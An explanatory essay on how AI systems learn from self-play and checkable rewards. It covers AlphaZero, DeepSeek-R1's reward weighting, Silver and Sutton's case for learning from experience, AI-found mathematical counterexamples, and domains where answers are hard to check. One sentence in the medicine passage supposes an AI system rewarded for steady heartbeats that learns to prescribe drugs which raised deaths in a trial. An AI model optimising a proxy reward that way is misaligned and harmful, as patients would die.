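Game-playing programs were the first clear evidence that a machine could learn more than its human teachers knew. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The researchers also trained a similar program to imitate strong human players. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played less well.

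AlphaZero, its successor, used the same method for chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. It started with only the rules and played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, or about 1,400 a second. The games were data that no person had produced, and the rules determined who won each one.

Developers train today's reasoning models in a similar way on problems with checkable answers. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and receives rewards for success. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek had a model write several solutions to each problem, and a program checked the final answers. Each solution then received a weight:

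weight = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model writes 16 solutions and 4 are right. If a right solution scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution then gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the steps in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. Training of this kind raised the score of R1-Zero, an early version that was given no human-written examples of reasoning at this stage, from 15.6% to 71.0% on a difficult American school mathematics competition.

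If all 16 solutions are wrong, each gets a weight of zero and the model learns nothing. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem has about a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. With a 0.01% chance of solving it, the chance of at least one success falls to 0.16%. A language model therefore needs some skill before it can learn by trial and error, and it gets that skill from the human record.

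A right-or-wrong result also carries at most one bit of information, so a hundred million checked answers provide no more than 12.5 megabytes. The text used to train V4-Pro contains about 11.5 terabytes. Checking answers is an inefficient way to teach a model facts, but it can show the model which ways of using its knowledge succeed.

### The case for experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They say AI companies have used, or will soon have used, most of the human data that can improve a strong model. A system that only imitates people also inherits their mistakes. One trained on the expert writing of 300 years ago would have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms.

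Their example of the alternative is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs for a computer to check. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by trial and error.

Silver and Sutton want to extend this approach beyond mathematics by taking rewards from measurements of the world, such as a person's heart rate, a student's exam results or carbon dioxide levels in the air. They object to relying on experts to judge a system's plans in advance, because experts may reject a good idea they do not understand. But these measurements arrive far more slowly than the results of computer games, and a system cannot safely try a million treatments on a patient.

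### Two results that nobody had written down

In 2026, AI models found mathematical results that were not in the human record. One concerned Paul Erdős's 1946 question of how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A suitable square grid gives slightly more than n pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that if the maximum is written as a power of n, the exponent approaches 1 as n grows.

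In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved this. It follows that there are arbitrarily large sets of points with at least

n^(1 + δ)

such pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. However small δ is, these sets eventually have more pairs than Erdős's grids. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning…* (2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

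By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerned functions made of polynomials and a quantity called the Jacobian determinant, which measures how much a function stretches or squeezes space around each point. It stated that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial function reverses the first. For example, the function that turns (x, y) into (x + y², y) has a determinant of 1 everywhere, and the function that turns (x, y) into (x − y², y) reverses it.

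To check a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematician calculates the determinant and confirms that two different inputs give the same output, so the function cannot be reversed. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (2026) noted that this counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find it. Forethought says that new ideas at first lack human writing about them, and Tao's explanation is an early example of such writing.

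Both results show that models can add to human knowledge as well as absorb it. The models still depended on the human record, since they learned their mathematics from text that people wrote. The answers followed logically from mathematics that people already knew, so the models could reach them with enough reasoning. Reasoning alone could not establish a historical fact such as when a particular parish bell cracked.

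### Where answers are hard to check

Computers can check a proof or run a program in seconds, but in most of science, checking an idea requires a physical experiment. Simulations can help, though they are only as reliable as the knowledge people have built into them. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* points out that scientific papers mostly record the end of the research process and leave out failed attempts and discussions between colleagues.

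Substituting a quick check for a slow one can be dangerous, as an example from medicine illustrates. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. But when Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) compared two of these drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients taking a drug died, against 26 of 743 taking the placebo. An AI system rewarded for steady heartbeats would have learned to prescribe the drugs. Detecting the extra deaths took a trial that followed patients for ten months on average.

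Nobody can repeat a historical event to check a claim about it. The Thames froze in London in early 1814, so a hard frost that year is plausible, but that does not prove the frost cracked the parish bell. A model could compare the printed history with other sources and find a contradiction. To settle the date, someone would need the churchwardens' accounts or another record from the time.

Ethical questions have no answer key that everyone accepts. A developer can reward a model for agreeing with a panel of people, but the model then learns that panel's views, and a different panel might have chosen differently. Researchers can collect more facts about how a policy affects people, which can settle part of a dispute. But they cannot measure how much one person's freedom should count against another's safety, so a model still has to learn from what people have argued and from people who still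 disagree.
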